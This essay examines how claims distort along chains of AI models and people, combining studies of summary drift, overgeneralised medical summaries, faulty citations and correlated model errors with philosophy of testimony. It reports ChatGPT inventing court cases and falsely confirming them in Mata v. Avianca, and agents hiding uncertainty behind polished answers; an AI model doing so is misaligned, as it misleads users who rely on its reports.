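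Models in Cao and Dou's chains added more than they left out. In chains with a single model, 15 percent of the final versions contained something new, 11 percent contradicted the original claim, 7 percent had lost it and 4 percent kept only part of it. In chains with five different models, 29 percent contained something new and 21 percent contradicted the original. Additions probably outnumbered omissions because a one-sentence claim contains little to omit.

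In the chains with one model, the first step did more damage than later steps did on average. After that step, 75 percent of claims kept their meaning, and 63 percent survived all five. If every step had lost the same share of claims, as the simplest serial formula assumes, only 23 percent would have survived. A model may mostly keep its own wording once it has rewritten a text. The average also combines models that preserve most claims with models that lose many, which would produce the same pattern. In the mixed chain, the largest drop, from 79 to 42 percent, came when Mistral 7B took over at the fourth step. This looks like the effect of one weak model, but the order of the models never changed, so the earlier models' changes to the text may have contributed.

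Averages hide even more in Laban and colleagues' experiment, where about 80 percent of the damage to documents came from a few large failures rather than small losses at each step. Each of these failures removed at least a tenth of the document's score, and GPT 5.4 completed 45 percent of its runs without one. A short test is also a poor guide to performance over a long chain. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 92 and 91 percent after two steps, but finished at 48 and 64 percent.

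Weaker models in this experiment mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. This is only partly an improvement for anyone further down the chain, because a missing paragraph is easier to notice than a wrong number. The figures also go out of date quickly. GPT 4o, from 2024, ended at 15 percent, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, ended at 72 percent. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

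### Which details go first

Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment used a news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the text eventually shrank to about 50 words. The city's name survived every time, and sums of money and quantities usually did too. But half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase", disappeared after a single step, and quotations, percentages and the story's one duration, "two years", disappeared nearly as fast. Asking for a version for a human reader at the end did not restore the missing details.

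In a second experiment in the same paper, relaying made tentative texts more confident and overconfident ones less so. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly certain, and scored how assertive each was on a scale from 0 to 10. The versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. Careful research writing is usually at the tentative end, so relaying a trial report would probably make it sound more confident than the original.

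*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) used the term *attractor*, borrowed from the study of human culture, for a stable form towards which different versions of a story converge. But *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that repeated rewriting can also end in a cycle or keep diverging.

### What slows the drift

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed text through chains of translations and found that stricter instructions and less random output reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. Zeng found that the format of the message also matters, at least for weak models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about 20 percent of the facts when it first converted a note into a form with fixed, labelled fields, but only about 5 percentage points more over the next five steps, compared with 22 points in ordinary prose. For a short chain, Zeng recommends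 plain prose with an instruction to keep every detail, because converting the note into a form loses so many facts at the start.

Cao and Dou attached a record to each claim, stating its source, its evidence, how well supported it was and how it had been passed on. About 97 percent of claims then kept their meaning through five steps in the chains with one model, and 96 percent did in the mixed chain. Knowing the source may not explain all of this striking improvement, because the record also had a separate field for the claim, which encourages copying, and the experiment did not test the parts of the record separately. The record helped keep unsupported claims labelled as unsupported, but it did not make any claim better supported.

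### Summaries that claim more than the study

A single summary can cause much of the distortion that a long chain causes. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without specifying how many, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When the models were simply asked to summarize them, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion was 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3 70B.

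These figures are from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a replication on current models. At the time, newer models mostly did worse than older ones, so it is unsafe to assume the problem has gone away by itself. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may be partly responsible, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones.

One of the abstracts reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar "through 26 weeks" in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for improving blood sugar control in young people with the disease. It kept the age group but left out the 26 weeks, the doses and the comparison with a placebo.

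The study's measure only partly fits the drug-trial example. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts as broadening the claim, although many readers would barely notice the difference. But a summary that keeps the past tense and omits "over 12 weeks" may not count, so the rates don't show how often summaries omit a trial's duration or age limit.

Instructing models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Setting the models to produce the least random output cut the odds by 76 percent.

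A more specific instruction seems to help. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, describe a newsletter for doctors that uses OpenAI models to summarise clinical trials. The researchers checked summaries of 96 trial abstracts, counting a detail as correct only if it was both present and right. When told only to summarise the abstract, the models got the patient population right 92 percent of the time, the comparison groups 76 percent and the number of patients 45 percent. When the instruction listed the details to include, these figures rose to 98, 95 and 85 percent. The paper is from August 2026, but the researchers mainly tested models from 2023 and 2024. A single reviewer compared the summaries with the abstracts and did not check how long the trials lasted.

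The newsletter's models read only abstracts, because most of the full articles were behind paywalls. That can bias a chain before the first model writes anything. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different places. Outside the social sciences and humanities, papers tended to state it more strongly in the abstract than in the discussion. A summary can therefore be faithful to the abstract and still claim more than the researchers did in their discussion.

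Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23 percent rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words stayed about as common. The timing suggests but does not prove that AI-assisted writing is removing the hedges. Medical abstracts may not have changed similarly.

### References that do not support the sentence

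A reader can recover a lost qualification if the summary leads back to the right passage, but AI assistants often get sourcing wrong. In one of the largest audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Forty-five percent of the answers had a significant problem. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, and included false claims attributed to news organisations that had never made them. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, while every other assistant was below 25 percent.

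These figures are for the assistants of 2025, which were already improving. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, 51 percent of answers had significant problems in a BBC study published that February, compared with 37 percent in the later study. The rates also combine errors in finding the right story with errors in relaying it.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) audited 14 models as "deep research" agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. Their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider's models did worst on whether those pages supported the claims they were cited for. Searching more widely made this support worse without affecting the links. These failures are hard to catch because a hurried reader may check only that the link works and the page is relevant.

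Tests give different estimates of how often a source supports the claim attached to it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the rate ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. It also cites a 2026 test on requests from real users, in which the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality.

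If a report by several AI agents contains an error, we also need to know which agent introduced it. In the method from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), human annotators compare a sentence in the final report with the notes that the research agents gave to the writing agent. This can show that the writing agent misread a note. But a sentence can match a note that misreports the source paper, so someone has to make the same comparison at every step.

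### Mistakes between agents

Agents rarely correct the mistakes they pass to each other. In some of the weak model's chains, Zeng replaced one person's name with a false one after the third step. The false name remained after the sixth step in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format, and true names survived about as often. Nothing else in the note indicated the correct name, so no model could have restored it from the note alone. The other eleven facts were not detectably affected, although for notes in free prose the experiment could not rule out a loss of up to 13 percentage points.

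An AI system may also fail to correct a claim when it has access to the evidence. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) studied agents that take over part of a task from another agent and receive its notes. Every model tested tended to follow an outdated note when it had only that note and the underlying evidence, at rates between 69 and 97 percent. The more capable models resisted the outdated note when they also had a current one that agreed with the evidence. If this holds for summaries of trials, the second AI system may miss a fault in an extract even when it also has the trial report.

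*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed medical questions, programming tasks and other problems over several rounds. The runs failed more often because agents did not correct a mistake or handled disagreement badly, for example by ignoring a correct minority answer, than because of isolated mistakes in the first round. Many of the problems emerged after the agents first saw each other's replies. Because the study covered only failed runs, its results do not show how often such systems fail.

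An earlier analysis put more weight on how people set up the systems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes the 2025 work of Cemri and colleagues, who examined seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. In one classification, about 42 percent of failures came from poor specifications, such as unclear roles, and about 37 percent came from problems between agents, including cases where one agent had information that another never received.

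Counting false statements can miss this last kind of loss. Cao and Dou report that in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), which tracked individual claims from agent to agent, the score for invented content can fall while factual accuracy also falls slightly. Doubt can disappear in the same way. In an example from *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), an agent is unsure which of several company founders a question refers to, but passes on a polished answer that gives the next agent no reason to ask which founder was meant.

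### How the age limit and the 12 weeks disappear

None of these experiments followed the sentence about the drug, but together they suggest how it might change:

- *Trial report:* "In adults under 65, the drug lowered the rate of relapse over 12 weeks."
- *Extract:* "The drug lowered the rate of relapse in adults under 65."
- *Summary:* "The drug prevents relapse."

The 12 weeks are probably lost first. The duration in the library story was among the details that disappeared fastest, Llama's summary of the diabetes trial kept the age group but dropped the 26 weeks, and the newsletter's researchers did not score duration. The damage at this stage is modest, and a reader who knew that the extract was incomplete could look up the rest.

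The age limit is more robust, since even the bare instruction produced the right patient population 92 percent of the time. It is more at risk in the second step, where the system writes a short text from the extract and may drop the limit because a sentence about "the drug" in general sounds complete without it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, warn that different audiences can interpret such unquantified statements differently. The patient may take as a promise what the nurse understands as a tendency in the patients studied.

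The word "prevents" changes the content of the claim. A similar change appeared when ten doctors tried an AI tool that summarises medical records. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports that one summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" where the record had "moderate". The doctors complained more often about missing information than about invented information.

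Later links are unlikely to reverse any of this, since a chain that carries false names intact would presumably carry "prevents" intact too.

### People as links

People also distort what they relay, but few studies compare them directly with models. Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts write for other doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Expert summaries are a high standard to compare models with. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate, and a busy nurse's retelling might be less careful than a press release or an expert's summary.

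Longer chains of models resemble human retelling more closely. Ghafouri and Ferrara cite decades of research showing that people simplify stories when they retell them, lose track of sources and express less uncertainty with repetition. One difference is that emotional content spreads well among people, while the model chains toned it down.

They also gave human readers either original texts or texts that had been through 100 AI relays. The readers found the relayed versions more credible and better written, but remembered fewer facts from them. Most claims go through far fewer than 100 relays, but the result is still worrying because it suggests that readers at the end of a chain cannot judge from their impression of a text how much information it has lost.

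Most of the experiments end when a person reads the output. Real chains often continue, as when a nurse explains an AI summary to a patient, who then types what they remember into a chatbot. None of these studies measured how often someone who reads that a drug "lowers the rate of relapse in adults under 65" then tells a patient that it prevents relapse.

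## When does a second source or a check add no support?

Someone who suspects that a claim has changed as it passed along a chain can ask a second source, or ask the first whether it is sure. Both are sensible habits, but both can make a person more confident without giving them any better reason to believe the claim. Philosophers have studied a closely related problem called *transmission failure*, in which a person reasons correctly from a justified premise but gains no support for the conclusion.

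### How support passes from a premise to a conclusion

Most inferences do not have this fault. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013), Ted checks the weather app on his phone one freezing morning and sees that it is −30°C. He concludes that he has never been out in such cold before. His justification for believing the reading transmits to this conclusion, which requires three things:

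1. Ted has justification for the premise, based on some piece of evidence.
2. He knows that the conclusion follows from the premise.
3. He has justification for the conclusion, at least in part, *because* he meets the other two conditions.

The word "because" distinguishes transmission from *closure*. Closure requires only that someone who meets the first two conditions also has justification for the conclusion, from any source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* illustrates the difference with two pigs. If Albert is a pig and Brutus belongs to the same species, Brutus is a pig. But if the two are unrelated, Albert's being a pig isn't what makes Brutus one.

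In Crispin Wright's best-known example of transmission failure, Jessica and Jocelyn are twins whom you cannot tell apart. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, conclude that she is Jessica, and infer that she is not Jocelyn. The inference is valid, but the girl's looks support "this is Jessica" only if you already have some reason to think that she is not Jocelyn, perhaps because Jocelyn is abroad. That prior reason is what justifies your conclusion that she is not Jocelyn, and the girl's looks add no support to it.

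Suppose a school has 100 girls, including the twins, and each is equally likely to come round the corner. When you see from the girl's face that she is one of the twins, the probability that she is Jessica rises from 1 to 50 percent, but the probability that she is not Jocelyn falls from 99 to 50 percent. Seeing her face is therefore evidence for the premise that she is Jessica, but evidence against the conclusion that she is not Jocelyn, which follows from that premise.

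Now suppose the girl shows you a passport in Jessica's name. If she were Jocelyn, the passport would have a different name in it, so it supports "this is Jessica" even if you had no earlier reason to rule out her twin. That support therefore does transmit to "this is not Jocelyn", even though the premise and conclusion are the same as before.

Wright's general explanation is that transmission fails when evidence supports a claim only given some background information, and the claim entails part of that information. For example, a boiling kettle shows that the liquid inside is at about 100°C only if the liquid is water and the kettle is near sea level. So someone who concludes from the boiling that the water is at 100°C can't then use that temperature to conclude that they are not on a high mountain.

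A second source can add support even when there is already a reason for the conclusion. A traveller on the way to Edinburgh sees the sign at Newcastle station, and five minutes later the ticket controller says that the train is not yet in Scotland. The traveller already had good reason to think that this was not Edinburgh, and now has another. The controller's word would have been enough even if the traveller had slept through Newcastle, whereas the girl's face gives no support without the earlier reason to rule out Jocelyn.

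### Asking a source about itself

Both encyclopedia articles discuss inferences that one person makes, not testimony. Their idea fits chains of reliance imperfectly, because a user who questions an AI system receives a new answer instead of drawing a conclusion from the old one. But the same kind of dependence can arise. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a drug and cites three papers. The user asks whether the papers are real, the chatbot says yes, and the user takes this as confirmation. The second answer adds support only if the chatbot is reliable about which papers exist, which is what the user wanted to find out.

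Alspector-Kelly's account of transmission failure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, comes closer to this case. In one example, someone tries to find out whether an informant is sincere by asking her. Her sincerity is an *enabling condition* of the inquiry, because nobody can learn anything from her answer unless she is sincere. The condition is also *opaque*, because she would say yes whether or not she was sincere. Alspector-Kelly calls such an inquiry "procedurally self-defeating".

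In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in federal court in New York, a lawyer made the mistake of checking ChatGPT's citations by asking ChatGPT. In 2023 the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case, and it answered that it was. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it answered that they were real too and that he could find them in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis.

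Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, and neither could the judge, P. Kevin Castel. When he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, they filed text that had also come from ChatGPT. In June 2023 he fined two of the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Schwartz told the court that he had not realised ChatGPT could make cases up. His assumption that it could not played the same role as the assumption that Jocelyn was abroad. Given that assumption, ChatGPT's first answer was already good evidence that *Varghese* existed, and without it the later answers were as doubtful as the first. The pages of invented legal reasoning added detail but no support, because a system that can invent a case's name can also invent its text.

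A check can also add only a little support. Suppose a chatbot confirms every real source that users ask about and 90 out of every 100 invented ones. If a source is as likely to be real as invented, a yes raises the probability that it is real from 50 percent to about 53 percent. A no would be far more informative, because the chatbot says no only to invented sources. A chatbot that looks up each source in a library catalogue before answering may do much better, because the catalogue would not list a source that did not exist. But a user who sees only the word "yes" may be unable to tell whether the chatbot looked anything up.

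### Building a track record from a source's own reports

*Bootstrapping* is the attempt to show that a source is reliable by using its own reports. In Jonathan Vogel's example, Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. She sees that the gauge reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and infers from the two that the gauge is right on this occasion. She does this many times and concludes from her long list of apparent successes that the gauge is reliable. But a broken gauge would have given her an equally perfect list, because she never looks in the tank.

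A nurse could do the same with an AI summariser. She reads 50 of its summaries, believes each one, and notes each time that the summary matches what she now believes about the trial. She then tells a colleague that the system has never been wrong.

Bootstrapping is a particular problem for philosophers who let people trust a source without first having reasons to think it reliable. McBride (2017), in *Interim Review*, objects that such views make it "too easy" to move from basic knowledge, which rests on no other knowledge, to further knowledge. A non-reductionist who lets the nurse believe each summary by default has to explain why she may not treat the summaries together as evidence that the summariser is reliable. The explanation is simple on a view like Crispin Wright's, because she needed an independent reason to think the summariser reliable before she could believe even the first summary,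 so the other 49 cannot supply it.

Another diagnosis is that bootstrapping has no special flaw. If it is an open question whether a source is reliable, its word should not settle any question, including that one. This removes the puzzle, but it moves a long way towards reductionism and seems too strict for a stranger's directions to a hotel. Non-reductionists can instead say that each of the nurse's 50 beliefs may be reasonable, but that her exercise did not test the summariser because no result could have counted against it. This seems the better reply, because it explains why the list is worthless without giving up default trust.

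A less obvious form of bootstrapping occurs when developers use one language model to grade another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models, then compared the resulting scores with the true ones. Each model used as a judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was sometimes especially large for models from the judge's own company. Judges also understated the accuracy of better models, which lost marks when they were right and the judge was wrong. A model graded against its own answers would always get full marks, just as Roxanne's gauge does when it is checked against its own readings.

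### A report that comes back to its first speaker

A claim can also return to the person who first made it. Stephen Wright (not Crispin Wright) discusses such cases in *Circular testimony* (2016). Agatha sees from across the street that Jesus College is on fire. She phones Francesca with the news, and Francesca describes the burning building to Anna, who does not know the college. Anna texts the description to Stacy, who recognises the building, phones Agatha and tells her that Jesus College is on fire. Each listener believes the news without hesitation. Stephen Wright thinks that Stacy's call adds nothing to Agatha's justification, because its only basis is what Agatha saw.

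He compares this with a case in which Charlie measures the temperature of a liquid with a gauge and a screen. Both show 19°C, but Charlie doesn't know that the screen only displays whatever the gauge reads.

Stephen Wright uses the circle to argue against *internalism*, the view that a hearer's justification depends only on reasons available to the hearer's mind. Agatha seems to have gained such a reason, because a friend she trusts has told her about the fire. If that doesn't improve her justification, then something outside her mind must matter too, such as where Stacy got the news.

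Egeland's *Epistemic Internalism and Testimonial Justification* defends internalism by separating justification from other things we might want for a belief. In his example, two ten-year-olds, Barry and Larry, attend boarding schools that seem identical to them. Their teachers are equally honest and tell them the same things, but the schools are in different places, and what the teachers say is almost always true at Barry's school and usually false at Larry's. Barry gains a great deal of knowledge and Larry very little. Egeland thinks they are equally justified in believing their teachers because they have the same reasons. Similarly, Agatha gains justification from Stacy's call, but no entitlement and no better claim to know. She would also be less to blame if she turned out to be wrong.

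The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Egeland accepts that Stacy's call does not make Agatha's belief more reliable. The remaining dispute is partly over the word "justification". Egeland's position also depends on Agatha not knowing how the news reached Stacy. If Stacy mentioned that she had heard it from Anna, who had heard it from Francesca, Agatha would realize that the news from her own phone call had come back to her, and even an internalist could then say that she had lost her extra reason.

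In a second version of the story, each listener thinks carefully about whether the news is plausible before passing it on. Stephen Wright allows that Agatha may now gain some justification, because three people have had a chance to notice a mistake. How much she gains depends on how often they would have stopped a false report. If each listener stops one false report in five and no true ones, a false report gets back to Agatha about half the time and a true one always does. Hearing it again would roughly double the odds that the college is on fire. The gain would be smaller if the listeners would all have missed the same mistakes.

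AI systems can create circles that are harder to notice. Suppose a hospital posts an AI summary of the drug trial on its website. A month later, a nurse who remembers the summary asks an AI research agent about the drug. The agent finds the hospital's page and paraphrases it, and the nurse concludes that a second source confirms the first. The new wording hides that the answer comes from the same summary, so the nurse is in Charlie's position with the two instruments. Egeland would presumably count her as better justified than before, but she is no more likely to be right.

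### The case that such inferences do justify

Philosophers disagree about whether inferences like the one about the twins fail to transmit justification. The disagreement goes back to G. E. Moore, who claimed to prove that material things exist by observing that he had a hand. Crispin Wright holds that seeming to see a hand justifies "here is a hand" only for someone who already has some right to accept that there is a material world, so the proof cannot supply that right. Pryor (2004), in *What's Wrong with Moore's Argument?*, defends the proof. On his view, which he calls dogmatism, experience justifies a belief directly unless there is reason for doubt, so Moore needs no prior justification for his conclusion, and the justification for "here is a hand" can transmit to it.

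Pryor argues that the proof seems so feeble because it cannot change a sceptic's mind. A sceptic who doubts that there is a material world must also distrust their experience of the hand, and so cannot accept the premise. The proof can therefore justify its conclusion even if it cannot settle a doubt about it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who has been out of touch for years and doubts that Barack Obama is president. He then learns that CNN and the *New York Times* both report that Obama is president. Because he trusts both outlets, this argument settles his doubt. The same reports and logic would not settle the doubt for a cousin who distrusts both outlets.

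Silins (2005), in *Transmission Failure Failure*, defends a similar position with a different example. A visitor to a zoo sees what looks like a zebra, believes that it is one, and infers that it is not a cleverly disguised mule. The standard objection is that the inference adds nothing, because the visitor needed a reason to rule out the mule beforehand. Silins replies that having a reason to believe something is different from believing it *for* that reason. Anyone who knows that Moby Dick is a whale and that whales are mammals has a reason to believe that Moby Dick is a mammal, but may never have put the two together. Drawing the inference gives them a justified belief they did not hold before.

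Another objection is that the animal's looks are no evidence against a clever disguise, since a well-disguised mule would look the same. Silins agrees about the looks, but argues that the visitor's reason for concluding that the animal is not a disguised mule is that it is a zebra, not that it looks like one. Similarly, two people may have learned in different ways that 243 is divisible by 81 and 3. If they both infer that it is not prime, they have the same reason, which is that it is divisible by those numbers.

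Silins is persuasive about how people come to hold beliefs, but a problem with the probabilities remains. Roger White uses probability theory to argue that inferences of this type do not transmit justification, and the example of the 100 schoolgirls shows why. Once you have seen the girl's face, the probability that she is not Jocelyn is 50 percent, and reasoning from "she is Jessica" cannot raise it. Someone who already knew that Jocelyn was abroad may, as Silins says, come to believe "she is not Jocelyn" because she is Jessica, but this changes the basis of the belief without making it more likely to be true.

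The opposing view also has a serious drawback. Philosophers who follow Crispin Wright may have to deny that people always know what they competently deduce from their knowledge, a principle most philosophers find hard to give up. Wright softens the result by allowing people an entitlement to accept very general assumptions without evidence, such as that there is a material world. It would be a stretch to extend this entitlement to the assumption that a particular chatbot does not invent court cases.

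For users of AI systems, the dispute matters mainly when they have no doubts. Suppose a lawyer reads in a chatbot's answer that the court in *Varghese* reached a certain decision, and infers without questioning it that the case exists. If we extend Pryor's view of perception to testimony, this inference can be justified. On Crispin Wright's view, the lawyer first needs some right to assume that the chatbot does not invent cases. Once the lawyer asks whether the case is real, they usually doubt the chatbot, and Pryor would agree that the chatbot cannot settle that doubt.

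### When two sources agree

Asking a second source avoids these circles, but that source may have the same blind spots as the first. Suppose two sources each give the right answer to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, out of 1,000 questions they will both be right on 810, both be wrong on 10, and disagree on the other 180. When they agree, they are right 810 times out of 820, or 98.8 percent of the time.

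Now suppose the second source is equally accurate but repeats 60 percent of the first one's errors. The first is wrong on 100 questions, and the second gives the same wrong answer on 60 of them. Both are right on 860. When they agree, they are right 860 times out of 920, or 93.5 percent of the time, which is not much better than the 90 percent for one source alone.

| Share of the first source's errors that the second repeats | How often they agree | Probability that an agreed answer is right |
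|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 82% | 98.8% |
| 30% | 86% | 96.5% |
| 60% | 92% | 93.5% |
| 90% | 98% | 90.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

Sources that share errors agree more often, so they seem more reliable even though their agreement provides less support. Shared errors also make a second source less useful for finding mistakes. An independent second source would contradict the first on 90 of its 100 errors, while one that repeats 60 of them would contradict it on only 40.

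The bottom row describes sources that never differ, such as a pharmacist and a leaflet that both repeat the same AI summary. Two AI systems that each read the trial report itself belong higher in the table, and how much higher depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

In the largest of these comparisons, Kim and colleagues examined language models' answers from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Picking at random from the three wrong options would have given 33 percent. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random choices.

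This 60 percent measures something different from the 60 percent in the calculation above, because it leaves out the questions that only one of the two models got wrong. Suppose two models are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions, and the second is wrong on half the questions that the first gets wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, the second repeats 30 percent of the first one's errors. An answer they agree on is then right about 96.6 percent of the time. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, it would be right about 99.6 percent of the time, so the shared errors make an agreed answer about eight times as likely to be wrong.

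*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes the cases Kim and colleagues leave out. The measure is the share of comparisons in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of all those in which at least one is wrong. It would be 43 percent for the pair of yes-or-no sources that share 60 percent of their errors, and about 5 percent for the independent pair.

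Using models from different companies seems to help less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company matched on their errors more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

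Some of this agreement in errors may come from the tests. If an answer key contains a mistake, two models that give the right answer will be counted as making the same error, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. Multiple-choice questions also include wrong options written to be tempting, so models may give the same wrong answer more often on these tests than when they answer in their own words.

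Shared errors can leave a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote did not show which one. A user who does not know which model is best might still prefer the vote to a model chosen at random. But a lawyer who sees most of 15 models agree would probably expect the answer to be right more often than 84 percent of the time.

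Forecasting gives a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together perfectly. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the typical error by about 8 percent, compared with 42 percent if the errors were independent. But some of the correlation may not reflect shared mistakes. If three excellent forecasters all give an event a 30 percent chance and it happens, they all have the same error even though none of them reasoned badly.

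A less accurate second source can add more support than a more accurate one if it shares fewer of the first source's errors. In the yes-or-no example, agreement from a source that is right 90 percent of the time but repeats 60 percent of the first source's errors adds only as much support as agreement from an independent source that is right about 61 percent of the time. A patient who has read one AI summary of the drug trial may therefore learn more from a pharmacist who skimmed the trial report than from a second, more accurate AI system.

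## What happens to reasons for doubt along the chain?

A pharmacist who skimmed the trial report might contradict the AI summary, which would give the patient a defeater, a reason to doubt the summary. But doubts, like claims, have to be passed along the chain, and sometimes only the claim reaches the patient. The patient may then believe something that a better-informed person earlier in the chain had good reason to question.

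### Kinds of defeater

*The Structure of Defeat*, by Graham and Lyons, explains the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to believe a claim is false. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to think you might have the same evidence even if the claim were false. If an object looks red and you learn that a red light is shining on it, your evidence is undercut because the object might look red whatever its colour, but you still have no reason to think it is some other colour.

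In the drug chain, the patient believes that the drug lowers the rate of relapse because the nurse read it in a summary. If the pharmacist mentions a larger trial in which the drug made no difference, that rebuts the claim. The pharmacist could instead undercut the claim by saying that the summariser has been mixing up trials all week. The drug may well work, but the summary would no longer be a good reason to think so.

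An undercutting defeater often concerns a single link, so the patient can overcome it by reaching the origin another way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes someone who sees blue widgets on an assembly line, learns that a blue light is shining on them, and then finds that one still looks blue in normal light. The blue light is still on, but it no longer gives any reason for doubt. Similarly, reading the trial report would restore the patient's justification even if the summariser went on mixing up trials, but it would not resolve the doubt raised by the larger trial.

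Jennifer Lackey also distinguishes doubts people have from doubts they ought to have, which she calls *normative defeaters*. A nurse who saw the summariser get a drug's name wrong yesterday may now doubt its output. If she thought nothing of the mistake, she still ought to have that doubt. For Lackey, a normative defeater must follow from evidence the person already has.

Sanford Goldberg's normative defeaters include things that a person should have known but has no evidence of. If a nurse's job includes reading safety notices and she didn't open the one about the summariser, she has a normative defeater in Goldberg's sense but not in Lackey's. Madison reports in *On Social Defeat* that Goldberg's least controversial examples also involve jobs. A daycare worker ought to know where the children are, even if one has got lost on an outing and the worker has no way of finding out where that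 child is.

Graham and Lyons reject both of Lackey's categories. Their main objection to the first is that Lackey lets a doubt defeat a belief even when the doubt is groundless. Suppose the patient becomes convinced, for no reason, that the nurse is lying. Lackey would say it is now irrational to go on believing the nurse. Graham and Lyons reply that the patient has to give up one of the two conflicting beliefs, and should give up the groundless one. This seems right, although some philosophers side with Lackey. Alvin Plantinga, for example, holds that if a cognitive disorder makes someone believe that his head is made of glass, he has a defeater for his belief that he is made of flesh and bone.

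They object to Lackey's normative defeaters because people can lose justification without having a duty to believe the opposite. Edwina phones David to say that it is raining, and Fiona phones to say that it isn't. David has no reason to trust one over the other, so he should stop believing that it is raining but not start believing that it is dry. The change in his total evidence is enough to defeat his belief. This is a simpler account of the nurse who saw the mistake and ignored it, but it does not cover the nurse with the unopened notice, whose evidence has not changed.

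### The persistent believer

Lackey's best-known case about defeaters concerns a speaker who ignores one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an eye doctor, Eyal, gives Persia eye drops and warns her that her vision will be unreliable for three hours. Eyal is highly reliable, but this time he is wrong, because the drops happen not to affect Persia. She has no reason to distrust him, but she ignores the warning. On her way out she sees a badger in the car park and believes that it is there. Later that day she tells her friend Fred about it.

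Persia's belief is unjustified because she had an undefeated reason to distrust her eyes. Fred has never heard of the drops and has good reasons to trust Persia. Lackey concludes that Fred is justified in believing there was a badger, and even knows there was one.

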